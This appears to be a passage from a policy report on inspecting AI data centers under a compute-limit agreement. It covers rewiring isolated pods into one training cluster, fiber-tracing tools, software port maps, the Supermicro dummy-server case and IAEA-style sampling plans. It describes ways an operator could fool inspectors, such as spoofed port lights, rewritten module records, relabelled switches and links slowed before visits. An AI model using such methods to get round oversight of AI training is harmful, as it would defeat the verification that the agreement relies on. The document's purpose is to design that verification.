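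The totals match because the formulas grow in proportion to N. Sixteen networks of 128 accelerators need as many parts as one network of 2,048, provided they all have two layers and use every port. If each leaf serves four whole servers in both cases, the cables below the leaves can stay where they are, and only the far ends of the cables above the leaves differ. Each leaf has one cable to each of 32 spines in the single network, and 16 cables to each of two spines in the smaller networks.

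An operator could therefore pass a count with the pods joined together. In each pod, a technician would unplug the spine ends of three cables and plug them into the next pod's spines, using the sockets that the same change freed there. This would move 48 of the 4,096 cables and connect the pods in a ring, with three 400 Gb/s cables between neighbors. The pods could then use the common method of passing partial sums around the ring to average a set of gradients the size of Llama's in about five seconds, less than Meta's 6.2-second training step. The number of switches, cables and transceivers would not change, and an inspector checking a sample of cables could detect the cheating only if the sample included one of those 48.

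One of Imbue's clusters was accidentally miswired. Its management software could not find the 320 switches, although they had power and cables. The engineers read through the wiring list, found that the top layer formed eight separate networks instead of one, and rewired it. Imbue mentions no change in the number of parts, so a count would probably have been correct both before and after the repair.

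Counting works much better if the agreement bans the backend network, as *AI 2040* proposes. Any backend switch is then a violation, wherever its cables go. Inspectors would still have to recognize one. In NVIDIA's B300 design with Ethernet storage, the 96 backend switches are the same model as the 20 that carry storage and management traffic. Without a backend, a hall built to this design should have 20 of these switches instead of 116. An inspector would easily notice 96 extra switches, but might accept one or two as part of another network.

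### What should an inspector find at one leaf?

The counts depend on how the operator assigned accelerators to leaf switches. In a rail-optimized network, accelerators in the same position in their servers form a rail, so servers with eight accelerators have eight rails. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the H200 describes groups of 32 servers, each group with eight leaf switches, one per rail. Leaf 1 connects to accelerator 1 in all 32 servers, leaf 2 connects to accelerator 2, and so on, so accelerators on the same rail in a group are one switch apart.

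A 2,048-accelerator cluster has eight such groups. At any leaf, an inspector should find 32 cables to 32 different servers, all from the same position in each server, and 32 cables to 32 different spines. Two cables to the same server or the same spine would contradict the declared layout.

In smaller clusters, one leaf has to serve several rails. Cisco (2026) published the connections for a cluster of four servers and 32 accelerators. One leaf connects to network cards 1, 3, 5 and 7 in every server, and the other to cards 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each leaf also has 16 cables to two spines, eight to each. By the same logic, a leaf in an isolated pod of 128 accelerators would serve two positions in each of 16 servers. An inspector would therefore see it connected to half as many servers as a leaf in the single network, and to two spines instead of 32.

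Racks with 72 accelerators have only four rails, one for each accelerator in a compute tray. Cisco counts 72 links per rack, or 18 per rail, on each of the GB300's two parallel networks. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes an eight-rack design in which each rail has one leaf per rack and six spines. That makes 56 switches for 576 accelerators, not counting the core, while the two-layer formula gives 27 with 64-port switches. The design deliberately leaves room to grow, and 18 accelerators fill less than half of a 64-port leaf. An operator with such a network could honestly declare twice the minimum number of switches.

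Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, propose removing the switches that connect different rails. They calculated the traffic for training several large models and found that more than 99% of pairs of accelerators exchange no data. Traffic between servers stays on one rail. In their design, each rail has a separate network. If accelerator 1 in one server has data for accelerator 2 in another, it first passes the data to accelerator 2 in its own server over the internal scale-up links, and the data then travels along rail 2. Mixture-of-experts models, which are made of many specialized parts, need more of this forwarding. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would slow the exchanges among those parts by 8 to 11%.

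Their results come from a mathematical model, but DeepSeek has built a similar network and used it to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the eight accelerators in a server connects to a different network, and the networks connect to each other only inside the servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that 2,048 accelerators processed 272.8 billion tokens per day with the separate networks and 272.5 billion with a single joined network. The difference is within measurement error.

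An inspector could mistake a rail-only network for a set of isolated networks. With 2,048 accelerators and 64-port switches, each of the eight rails needs eight leaf switches and four spine switches. The totals are again 96 switches and 4,096 links.

| Arrangement of 2,048 accelerators | Separate switch networks | Where the 32 upper cables of one leaf go | Can all the accelerators train together over the backend? |
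|---|---|---|---|
| One fat-tree | 1 | 1 to each of 32 spines | Yes |
| Rail-only | 8 | 8 to each of 4 spines | Yes, by forwarding data inside the servers |
| Isolated pods | 16 | 16 to each of 2 spines | No |

An inspector who traced only the cables between switches would find eight separate networks in the rail-only cluster and might conclude that the operator had divided it into eight pods. To avoid this mistake, inspectors have to treat each server, or each rack with its own scale-up network, as a junction that connects everything plugged into it. Imbue's eight accidental networks may have been like this, since its servers also had eight accelerators each, but Imbue does not say.

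For larger clusters, the totals can rule out some arrangements. With 64-port switches, a single fat-tree for 16,384 accelerators needs three layers and 1,280 switches, while 128 isolated pods of 128 need only 768. Finding 1,280 switches would therefore give inspectors good reason to doubt that the accelerators were in pods. Finding 768 would not show that they were, because DeepSeek's eight-network design needs the same number of switches and links between switches for 16,384 accelerators, and all of them could train together.

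### How much bandwidth could the parts carry?

Inspectors can use a count to calculate an upper limit on the bandwidth between pods before they trace any cables. Data can leave a pod only through cables that cross its boundary, so the bandwidth out of the pod cannot exceed the number of those cables multiplied by the speed of each. Inspectors who don't know which cables cross must assume that every cable that could cross does. A pod of 128 accelerators, each with one 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) backend port, can send at most 6.4 TB/s over the backend. This is 49 times the rate that Llama's gradients require, so the limit is correct but too high to rule out training.

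The maximum bandwidth out of a pod falls as inspectors account for more cables. If they have traced all but two of the cables attached to the pod's servers and switches, those two can carry at most 100 GB/s out of it. That is too little for ordinary training at the speed of Meta's run, but more than enough for compressed training. An agreement with a 1 Mb/s limit therefore can't allow any unexplained fast cables.

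An extra switch is more worrying than an extra cable. One 64-port switch beyond the 96 declared could give each of the 16 pods four ports, or 200 GB/s in each direction. This would need no extra cables or transceivers, because a technician could move four cables in each pod from the spines to the new switch. Averaging gradients the size of Llama's would take about 7.6 seconds per step. If the accelerators kept computing during the exchange, each training step would take about a fifth longer than Meta's did.

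The extra switch could also be newer and faster. The switch in *Multi-Plane HyperX* has a total bandwidth of 102.4 Tb/s, enough to give each of the 16 pods 800 GB/s. This total is the same whether the operator configures the switch with 64 ports or 512, so inspectors should base the upper limit on a switch's total bandwidth instead of its number of ports.

These limits apply only to the networks that inspectors have counted, so the frontend and storage networks need separate limits. In NVIDIA's B300 design, the storage links of a 16-server pod add 1.6 TB/s in each direction.

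## How can inspectors tell where a cable goes and what a device is?

An operator could join 16 separate pods into one cluster by moving three cables in each pod, without changing the parts count. Inspectors therefore have to follow some cables from one end to the other. They also have to confirm that a box labeled as a slow switch or an eight-accelerator server really is one. Technicians already have good tools for following cables, because they need them to find faults. But inspectors can't assume, as technicians usually can, that whoever installed a cable was trying to get it right.

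### Following a fiber by hand

The table compares five methods. The times are rough estimates for two practiced people, one at each end of the cable, and don't include long walks between rows.

| Method | What it shows | Does it interrupt the link? | Minutes per cable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and port map | Where the operator says the cable goes | No | 1 | Anyone can print a label |
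| Visible light | Which two fiber ends belong together | Yes | 3 | Simple tools light only one strand |
| Clip-on identifier | Whether a fiber carries a signal, and in which direction | Usually not | 1 | Often fails on multi-strand cables |
| Reflectometer | Length of the fiber and position of its joints | Yes | 5 | Does not identify the port at the far end |
| Unplugging one end | Which port loses its signal | Yes | 2 | Relies on the operator's equipment |

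Inspectors can start with the labels. Under TIA-606, an American standard for labeling and documenting cabling, the installer gives each cable an identifier, puts it on a label near each end, and records where both ends go. A mismatch between the labels and the port map reveals a problem, but a match tells the inspector little, because a technician who moves a plug can also print a new label. Labels are even less informative on a trunk, a thick cable that carries dozens or hundreds of strands between two patch panels, because the label on the outside doesn't show which strand comes out at which socket.

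An inspector can directly check where a fiber goes by sending visible light through it. A working link uses infrared light, which people can't see, according to FOA (the Fiber Optic Association). The inspector unplugs one end of the fiber, attaches a small red laser, and has a colleague look for a red glow at the other end. The light passes through patch panels, and Fluke Networks, which makes cable testers, recommends the method for working out which sockets on two panels are connected. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives a range of up to a few kilometers, far more than a data hall needs, and describes the method as especially useful where documentation is poor.

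A simple tool, however, lights only one of the eight strands in a typical backend cable. The other seven could go somewhere else, since some cables divide into several plugs at the far end. Inspectors would need something like the tester in Fiber Instrument Sales' *Visual Fault Locators*, which checks every strand in a multi-fiber connector. Even that would show only where the light comes out, not the route it took, because the cable's jacket normally hides the light along the way. FS, a seller of network parts, warns that a dark or thick jacket can hide even the glow from a break. A glow at the declared end also doesn't rule out a second end, because someone could have inserted a splitter, a small passive part that divides the light between two fibers.

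A clip-on identifier works while the link is in use. It bends the fiber slightly so that a little light escapes. Grozdanovic's *Fiber Identifier* explains that a detector on each side of the bend shows which way the signal is traveling. An inspector can use the identifier to quickly test a cable that the operator has declared unused. The identifier can't show how much data the cable carries, because an ordinary network link sends light continuously even when it has no data to send. To find one fiber in a bundle, an inspector can connect a light that flickers at a set rate to one end, then look for the flicker partway along. VIAVI Solutions' *FI-10/-11 Optical Fiber Identifiers* lists detection at three such rates.

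The clip needs access to a single strand or a flat ribbon of strands. On a round cable with eight strands inside, it may detect light without showing which strand the light came from, and it can't reach the strands inside a trunk at all. Many data centers also use fiber that loses little light when bent. The test-equipment maker EXFO says that traditional clip-on detectors don't get enough light out of this fiber, and sells a model that adjusts the bend. The clip can also weaken the signal enough to cause errors on a link that was already weak. The maker's figures for one model, the *AFL OFI-400 Optical Fiber Identifier with LCD*, include a loss of 0.8 decibels, or about 17% of the light, at one common wavelength.

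An optical time-domain reflectometer measures a fiber from one end by sending in a short pulse of light and timing the reflections from each connector, splice and break. Light travels about 20 centimeters per nanosecond in glass, so the reflection from a plug 50 meters away returns after half a microsecond. If the operator declared a direct 30-meter cable and the instrument shows 80 meters with a joint in the middle, the declaration is wrong. The instrument has trouble separating joints that are close together because a strong reflection briefly overloads its detector. It can therefore miss a short cable between two panels. It would also miss the rewiring that joined the 16 pods, since every fiber would still be the expected length.

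The most direct way to find out which two ports a cable connects is to unplug one end. The inspector pulls the plug at the leaf switch while a colleague watches the spine switch to see which port light goes out. This works even through patch panels, and the link usually recovers within a minute. If a transceiver carries two links, the inspector should pull only one fiber plug and leave the module in place, so that the other link keeps working.

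The port light is the weak point because the operator's software controls it. A dishonest operator could program a switch to turn off the light on the declared port when a different port loses its signal. To guard against this, the inspectors can unplug both ends of the fiber and send their own light through it. They can also disconnect every declared cable leaving a pod and check whether any machine inside can still reach another pod. This would reveal a hidden link in use, but a careful cheater would keep the link switched off until the inspectors had left.

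Tracing all 4,096 cables of the 2,048-accelerator cluster by hand would take two people about 205 hours, or five working weeks, at three minutes per cable. Inspectors could instead trace a sample, or use the operator's software to map the whole network and then check parts of that map by hand.

### Maps from the operator's software

On an Ethernet network, most switches and many servers can use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device sends a short message out of every port, typically every 30 seconds, with its name and the port number. The device at the other end of the cable stores the message but doesn't pass it on. An operator can collect these records from all the switches and produce a port map of the whole network in minutes. The messages pass through patch panels, so the map shows which devices a fiber run connects but not the panels in between.

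InfiniBand networks have a central program that searches for every device and connection. AMD's *Network Validation*, a guide for technicians who set up its accelerators, recommends two tools for inspecting these networks. The first, ibdiagnet, reports on the entire network, and the second, ibstat, lists a server's InfiniBand cards with the state and speed of each link. Technicians following the guide confirm that all eight of a server's backend cards appear, and an inspector could use the same list to check for extra cards.

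Both kinds of map show only connections that are switched on, and an operator can turn LLDP off on any port. An administrator can also change the device names in LLDP messages. An InfiniBand map covers one connected network, so a second network that uses separate switches and cards will not appear on it. A map can be incomplete even when no one is hiding anything, as Imbue's was before the company rewired its cluster.

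The speed that software reports is also a setting the operator can change. AMD's guide gives a one-line command that sets an Ethernet card to 400 Gb/s. Before a visit, the operator could use a similar command to select a lower speed that the card supports, then restore the higher speed afterward. Inspectors should record the highest speed the hardware supports, whatever the software reports.

Transceivers carry their own electronic records. Under the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which most newer high-speed modules follow, each module stores its maker's name, part number and serial number in a small memory. The switch reads this memory through the electrical connector, so an operator can list thousands of modules much faster than by pulling out each one to read its label. However, anyone with the right equipment can rewrite these fields. Sellers of compatible modules often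 do so to make one brand of switch accept another company's module.

All of this information comes from equipment that the operator controls, but inspectors can make it risky to falsify. The operator would first hand over the complete map and the list of modules. The inspectors would then choose which ports to check, so the operator could not correct just those entries. At each chosen port, they would trace the fiber with their own light and check that it ends where the map shows. They would also remove the module, read its serial number with their own reader, and compare that number with the printed label and the operator's list.

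A second test would detect software that shows a stored map instead of a live one. An inspector plugs a laptop into a switch port with LLDP turned on and gives the laptop a name made up on the spot. If the name doesn't appear on the map at that port within a minute or so, the map isn't live.

The map leaves out undeclared links, so the inspectors also have to start some checks in the hall, by picking cables and sockets and asking the operator to find them on the map. How many checks of each kind they need is a question of sampling.

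### How many wrong cables are innocent?

Inspectors will find some cables in the wrong place because someone made a mistake. Knowing how often this happens in honest data centers would help, but operators seldom publish their error rates. Google's engineers wrote in 2015 that a network with thousands of cables always has several cabling errors, and that technicians introduce more when they reconnect cables after repairs. Google built software to detect these errors. Imbue's wiring mistake affected a whole layer of switches. Neither account gives an error rate for a finished network in normal use.

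Repairs continue throughout a cluster's life. In its paper on Llama 3, Meta attributed 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to failures of network switches and cables. Whenever technicians replace a part, they may plug something into the wrong socket. A replacement module also has a new serial number, so even an honest operator's list can be out of date by the time inspectors arrive.

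The lack of a baseline matters because cheating may involve only a few cables. The rewiring that joined 16 pods moved 48 of 4,096 cables, or 1.2%. If honest mistakes affected 1% of cables, inspectors would expect about 41 wrong cables without any cheating, so they couldn't tell mistakes from cheating by counting errors.

Inspectors could judge whether miswiring was accidental by looking at where the wrong cables lead. A technician who misses the right socket will usually use one nearby, often on the same switch. A mistake within a pod doesn't break a limit on traffic between pods, but a cable that enters another pod does, whether or not anyone intended it. Cables between every pair of neighboring pods would be very hard to explain as an accident. The agreement could also require operators to check their wiring with software and fix the errors they find before each inspection. Operators already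 have good reason to do this, since wiring errors slow their networks, and they would then have less excuse for any errors that remained.

### The Supermicro case

The most detailed recent evidence about faking hardware to deceive inspectors comes from a US export-control case. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to send AI servers to China without the required licenses. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer."

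The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes allegations that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and then had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, described by prosecutors as non-working physical replicas, to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff.

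*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) gives more of the indictment's account of a company audit in August 2025. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators and a shuttle bus to their hotel. During the audit, Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and included 2,107 units in three warehouses. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor for an earlier audit, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The indictment also alleges that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

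In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to check on the servers. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies beforehand, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions under a false name, posing as an employee of the buyer's law firm.

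The stickers are the most important detail for inspectors. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report the allegation that the stickers came from the real machines. If so, the serial numbers were genuine and would have matched Supermicro's sales records if an officer had checked.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The deal requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*).

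Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large. The allegations against both are unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reported in August that an investigation led by the company's board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

Labels can also make real equipment look like something else. In a separate case in Houston, EconoTimes reports, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on equipment with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A data center could similarly label a backend switch as storage equipment to hide it.

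### Testing the device itself

It is easier to pass off a replica in a warehouse, where no one expects a boxed server to be running, than in a working data center, where inspectors can ask the operator to turn a machine on. A replica with nothing inside fails this test immediately, but a cheater could put a cheap computer in the case to light the indicator lamps and report a copied serial number. Inspectors should therefore give the machine a calculation that only the declared accelerators could finish in time, and measure the power it uses, which for a GB300 rack under full load is well over 100 kW.

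Inspectors can check equipment in storage by weighing it. Tom's Hardware describes the Supermicro dummies as empty shells. If that is accurate, a scale would probably have exposed them, since a server with eight H100 accelerators weighs about 130 kg. Weighing takes a few minutes and doesn't require opening the case. But a cheater who expected it could add metal, so inspectors should also open some boxes and pull out some trays.

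Internal identifiers are harder to move than stickers. Software on the server can read the serial number stored in an accelerator's electronics, but a fake machine can report any number it has been given. Recent NVIDIA accelerators allow a stronger test because each contains a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip digitally signs it with its key. Software that has only copied the serial number can't produce the signature.

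A valid signature still doesn't show that the chip is in the machine in front of the inspector. A fake server could pass the random number over the network to a real accelerator in another building and return the answer. Inspectors can prevent this by unplugging the machine's network cables and plugging their own laptop directly into the machine before they run the test. They would also have to search the machine for wireless parts.

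Ordinary transceivers and cables usually have no secret key, so inspectors have to test what the hardware can do. If a module labeled 400 Gb/s carries 400 Gb/s between two of the inspectors' own test devices, then for the purposes of the agreement it is what the operator declared, whoever made it.

A speed test can prove that a device is fast, but showing that a device is as slow as its label is much harder, because one that runs slowly during the test may only be on a setting that someone can reverse. Under a bandwidth limit, a cheater would want fast equipment that looks slow, and Scher and Thiergart raised this concern about approved slow cables. For the few devices that enforce the limit on a pod, inspectors could open the case and identify the chips, or replace the device with one they brought themselves.

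## How many cables and racks must be checked?

Tracing all 4,096 cables in the 2,048-accelerator cluster would take two inspectors about five weeks, so on most visits they could trace only a sample. The sample size depends mainly on how many wrong cables a cheater needs. If the cheater needs dozens, a few hundred traces will probably find one. If a single cable is enough, inspectors have to trace nearly all 4,096.

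### The sampling formula

Suppose a hall has N cables, D of them are wrong, and inspectors trace n cables chosen at random. Each wrong cable has a chance of n/N of falling in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. The chance that all D escape is therefore roughly (1 − n/N)^D. The inspectors decide in advance what chance of missing every wrong cable they can accept, and call it b. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

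n = N(1 − b^(1/D)),

rounded up to a whole number. If b is 5%, the detection probability is 95%.

The formula gives a slightly larger sample than needed. It treats the wrong cables as escaping the sample independently, but each one that escapes takes up an unsampled place and leaves fewer for the rest. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in nuclear inspections the formula gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact calculation does.

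Krieger and Burr work at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives this formula as the agency's basic method for choosing a sample size. To find D, the agency divides the amount of material it wants to be able to detect, called the goal amount, by the amount in one container. This assumes that a cheater empties each container it takes from, because that leaves the fewest containers for inspectors to find.

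An IAEA technical manual (1982) uses the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. The goal amount is 1,500 kg, or 75 containers, and the accepted chance of missing them all is 5%. The formula gives a sample of 470 containers. The agency counts even one short container in the sample as detection, which keeps the sample as small as possible.

### Applying it to the pods

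In a network, the goal amount is a data rate. To train at ordinary speed, the ring of 16 pods needs three 400 Gb/s cables between each pair of neighboring pods, or 48 in all. The table shows how many cables inspectors would have to trace to reach each of three detection probabilities.

| Violation | Wrong cables | All cables | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
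| 16 pods in a ring, three cables per pair | 48 | 4,096 | 59 | 192 | 248 |
| 16 pods in a ring, one cable per pair | 16 | 4,096 | 174 | 550 | 700 |
| One wrong cable | 1 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 3,687 | 3,892 |
| 128 pods in a ring, three cables per pair | 384 | 32,768 | 60 | 196 | 255 |

The IAEA's usual levels are 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high), so 95% is a strict standard. Raising the level from 90% to 95% adds 56 cables in the first row and 150 in the second.

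A cheater can make detection harder by accepting slower training. With one cable per pair, the ring would take about 15 seconds to average a set of gradients the size of Llama's, so training would run at less than half of Meta's speed. Inspectors would then need almost three times as many traces. With compressed training, the cheater would lose little speed.

Faster cables also require a larger sample. If each cable carried 800 Gb/s, two per pair would be enough, and the sample would rise from 248 to 367. Inspectors therefore have to recalculate the sample when the operator upgrades the network, even if the number of cables stays the same.

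A single wrong cable is a little artificial, because every switch port in this cluster is in use and plugging a cable into another pod's switch means first unplugging the one already there. If the technician swaps the two, both are wrong and the required sample falls to 3,181, which is still most of the hall. But such a swap joins only two pods, or 256 accelerators. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which applies similar sampling to AI chips, suggests that missing a violation of less than double the permitted computation may matter little, because models improve slowly as computation grows. The paper concerns limits on training runs, not pods, but the same reasoning would let an agreement concentrate on larger groups of joined pods.

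The last row shows that a hall with eight times as many pods needs only seven more traces, because the share of wrong cables is the same, about 1.2%. When the share is small, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a wrong cable is roughly three divided by the share. But this helps inspectors only if the cheater joins the whole hall. If the cheater joined just 16 of the 128 pods, only 48 of the 32,768 cables would be wrong, and inspectors would have to trace 1,983. An agreement must therefore state the smallest number of joined pods that inspectors must be able to detect.

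### Cables that are not on the list

All of these samples come from the operator's port map, which leaves out undeclared cables, so even tracing all 4,096 declared cables would not reveal an undeclared one.

Nuclear inspectors had the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

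To find undeclared cables, inspectors have to sample places, such as ports, racks and areas of floor, instead of entries on the list of declared cables. The declared cables already fill every backend port in this cluster, so an extra cable would have to use a frontend or storage port, a spare Ethernet port, or a card or switch that the operator has not declared. Because many of these ports are on the servers, inspectors could choose racks at random and check every port in them.

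Suppose the 256 servers stand four to a rack, in 64 racks. A careful cheater would put all of a pod's undeclared cables in one rack, which leaves 16 racks to find. The formula gives a sample of 11 racks for 95%. (The exact calculation gives 10.)

Sampling is much less useful for finding a hidden switch, which could be under the floor, above the ceiling panels or in a storeroom. If inspectors divided the floor plan into numbered squares and only one contained the switch, they would have to search 95% of the squares to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well search the whole floor. The IAEA compares the sites it inspects with their declared designs, and keeps the right to do so until it has verified that a site is decommissioned. For a data center, this would mean checking the building plans for rooms and cable routes that the operator did not mention.

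Data-center staff may know about a cable that inspectors would miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends whistleblower programs and staff interviews for finding both false declarations and undeclared activity. It cautions that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Two technicians could move 48 cables in an evening, so very few people need to know about a rewiring violation.

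### Scattered cables or whole pods?

Inspectors can also use stratified sampling, in which they divide the cables into groups, called strata, and draw a separate sample from each. The natural strata here are the 2,048 cables between servers and leaf switches and the 2,048 between leaf and spine switches. All 48 wrong cables in the ring are in the leaf-to-spine layer, so tracing 124 cables there would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a cheater who knew that inspectors sampled only that layer could instead join the pods by plugging servers into another pod's leaf switches.

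The IAEA's manual solves this by sizing each stratum's sample as if the whole violation were in that stratum. Inspectors would check 124 cables from each layer, or 248 altogether, and the overall detection probability would stay at 95% however the cheater divided the wrong cables between the layers. If a third of them are in the lower layer, inspectors have about a 37% chance of missing those and a 14% chance of missing the rest, so the chance of missing them all is about 5%. In the manual's test of the rule on a fuel plant with seven strata, the chance of missing a 1,500 kg diversion is between 4.3% and 4.9% for each of three ways of diverting it. The manual also models the inspection as a game in which the cheater chooses the best hiding places and the inspector chooses the best response, which gives almost the same sample sizes.

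In cluster sampling, inspectors choose a few groups at random and check everything in them. The IAEA has a related two-stage method for items in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. For this network, inspectors would choose a pod and check every socket on its 16 servers and six switches. A pod wired as declared has 256 backend cables, each with both ends inside the pod.

If the cheater has joined all 16 pods in a ring, every pod has at least one cable that leaves it. Inspectors would then be certain to find the violation by fully checking one pod, provided they read every cable correctly. If the cheater has joined only some of the pods, inspectors might choose one that isn't joined to any other, so they need to check several. The table compares the two designs at 95%.

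| Pods joined | Wrong cables | Scattered cables to trace | Whole pods to check | Cables in those pods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, three cables per pair | 48 | 248 | 1 | 256 |
| 16, one cable per pair | 16 | 700 | 1 | 256 |
| 8, three cables per pair | 24 | 481 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 8, one cable per pair | 8 | 1,280 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 2, by swapping two cables | 2 | 3,181 | 12 | 3,072 |

Checking whole pods works better when the cheater has joined many pods with few cables, while a scattered sample of cables is better if the cheater has put many cables into a few pods. Inspectors won't know which to expect, so a sensible plan includes some of both checks. Inspectors who check a whole pod look at every socket, so they can also find cables that are not on the operator's map, an advantage the table doesn't include.

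An agreement could make this much faster by requiring each pod's servers and switches to be placed together, with no patch panels shared between pods. Backend cables should then stay within the pod's racks, so inspectors could look for any that leave and trace only those, instead of all 256.

### Who chooses the cables?

The formula works only if inspectors choose items at random. The IAEA's manual warns against checking whatever is easiest to reach, because a cheater would falsify the items that are hard to reach. It also advises inspectors to number the items from 1 to N and select them with a table of random numbers, a calculator or a computer, rather than trust their own sense of what looks random.

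Tracing every sixteenth cable on the list can fail badly because the network's wiring repeats. Each pod has 256 cables, a multiple of 16, so the inspectors would check the same positions in every pod. If the cheater moved cables in the same three positions in each pod, the inspectors would find them only if the sample's starting point matched one of the three. With a random start, the chance of that is 3 in 16, or about 19%, even though the inspectors would trace 256 cables.

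The inspectors and the operator may not trust each other to draw the numbers. The operator could steer the draw away from any wrong cables, and might suspect the inspectors of steering it toward equipment they want to spy on. They could throw four ten-sided dice together to get a number up to 9,999, ignoring any number that is not on the list. Or each side could seal a secret number in an envelope, and they could then open the envelopes and add the two numbers, going back to 1 after 4,096. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random and neither knew the other's.

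The inspectors should draw only a few cables at a time, even if the operator handed over the port map before the first draw. Tracing 248 cables takes a pair of inspectors at least 12 hours, and if the operator had the full list of chosen cables at the start, a technician could fix them before the inspectors reached them.

### Misreadings and honest mistakes

The calculations so far assume that inspectors recognize every wrong cable they trace. To detect a defect, inspectors must both select the defective item and identify it as defective, and the IAEA treats the chances of these two steps separately. In plant-health inspection, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) similarly lists "efficacy of detection" as a separate factor in planning a sample.

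If inspectors recognize nine out of ten wrong cables they trace, they need to trace 276 cables to find the three-cable ring with 95% probability, compared with 248 if they recognize every one. If they recognize only half, they need to trace 496. If there is only one wrong cable, inspectors who recognize nine out of ten have a 90% chance of finding it even if they trace every cable in the hall.

These figures assume that misreadings happen by chance. False labels would mislead inspectors every time, so tracing 248 cables with their own light source would be better than reading all 4,096 labels.

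Inspectors can also make the opposite error and report a correct cable as wrong. The IAEA generally keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 1%. To achieve that over 248 traces, inspectors could misread a correct cable no more than once in about 25,000 traces. No single method is likely to be that reliable, but inspectors can trace a suspicious cable again in a different way before reporting it. If each method misreads a correct cable once in 200 traces, and the errors are unrelated, both will misread the same cable once in 40,000.

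Honest wiring mistakes are harder to deal with because those cables really are in the wrong place. If 1% of the cables were misplaced by accident, a sample of 248 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Under the IAEA's rule that one defect counts as detection, almost every honest operator with that error rate would fail. Inspectors should therefore apply the rule only to cables that enter another pod. If they find such a cable, they should draw a further sample to learn whether there are more, which the IAEA calls a follow-up plan.

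### Repeat visits

Inspectors could also trace fewer cables per visit and come more often. Tracing 59 randomly chosen cables gives a 50% chance of finding the three-cable ring. After five such visits, or 295 traces, the chance is about 97%. With only 19 cables per visit, the chance is 20% each time, and the cumulative chance reaches 95% on the fourteenth visit. At one visit a month, that would take more than a year, and the cheater might have finished training by then.

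Repeat visits help only if the wrong cables are in place when the inspectors arrive. Suppose an inspection has a 95% chance of detecting the cheating while the pods are connected. If the cheater connects them half the time and the inspectors come on random dates, the chance drops to about 48%. If the cheater knows the date, it could be zero. The IAEA's standard notice for routine inspections is at least 24 hours at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. Either would be too long for a data center, where a technician could move 48 plugs back in about an hour.

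The IAEA can also make some routine visits without notice, but its approach for fuel fabrication plants would suit data centers better. The plant operator regularly submits operating data to a "mailbox", and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice and compare the plant with the latest entry. A data center could submit its port map every day, before it knew whether inspectors were coming. The agency also inspects several sites at the same time, so that a country can't get the same material counted twice by moving it between them. Inspectors who count spare switches and transceivers would likewise need to inspect the operator's other buildings at the same time.

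### How many inspector-hours?

The plan below is for the 16-pod cluster. It assumes that a pair of inspectors takes three minutes to trace a cable with visible light, plus two minutes to walk to the next one when the cables are scattered. The times for searching racks and the building are guesses, and so is the 25% of extra time for delays, repeat traces and paperwork.

| Task for two inspectors | Time | Inspector-hours |
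|---|---|---|
| Trace all 512 cables in two random pods | 3 minutes per cable | 51 |
| Trace 248 scattered cables, 124 from each layer | 5 minutes per cable | 41 |
| Check every socket in 11 random racks | 30 minutes per rack | 11 |
| Search the hall and storerooms | 4 hours | 8 |
| Allowance for delays | One quarter of the above | 28 |
| Total | | 139 |

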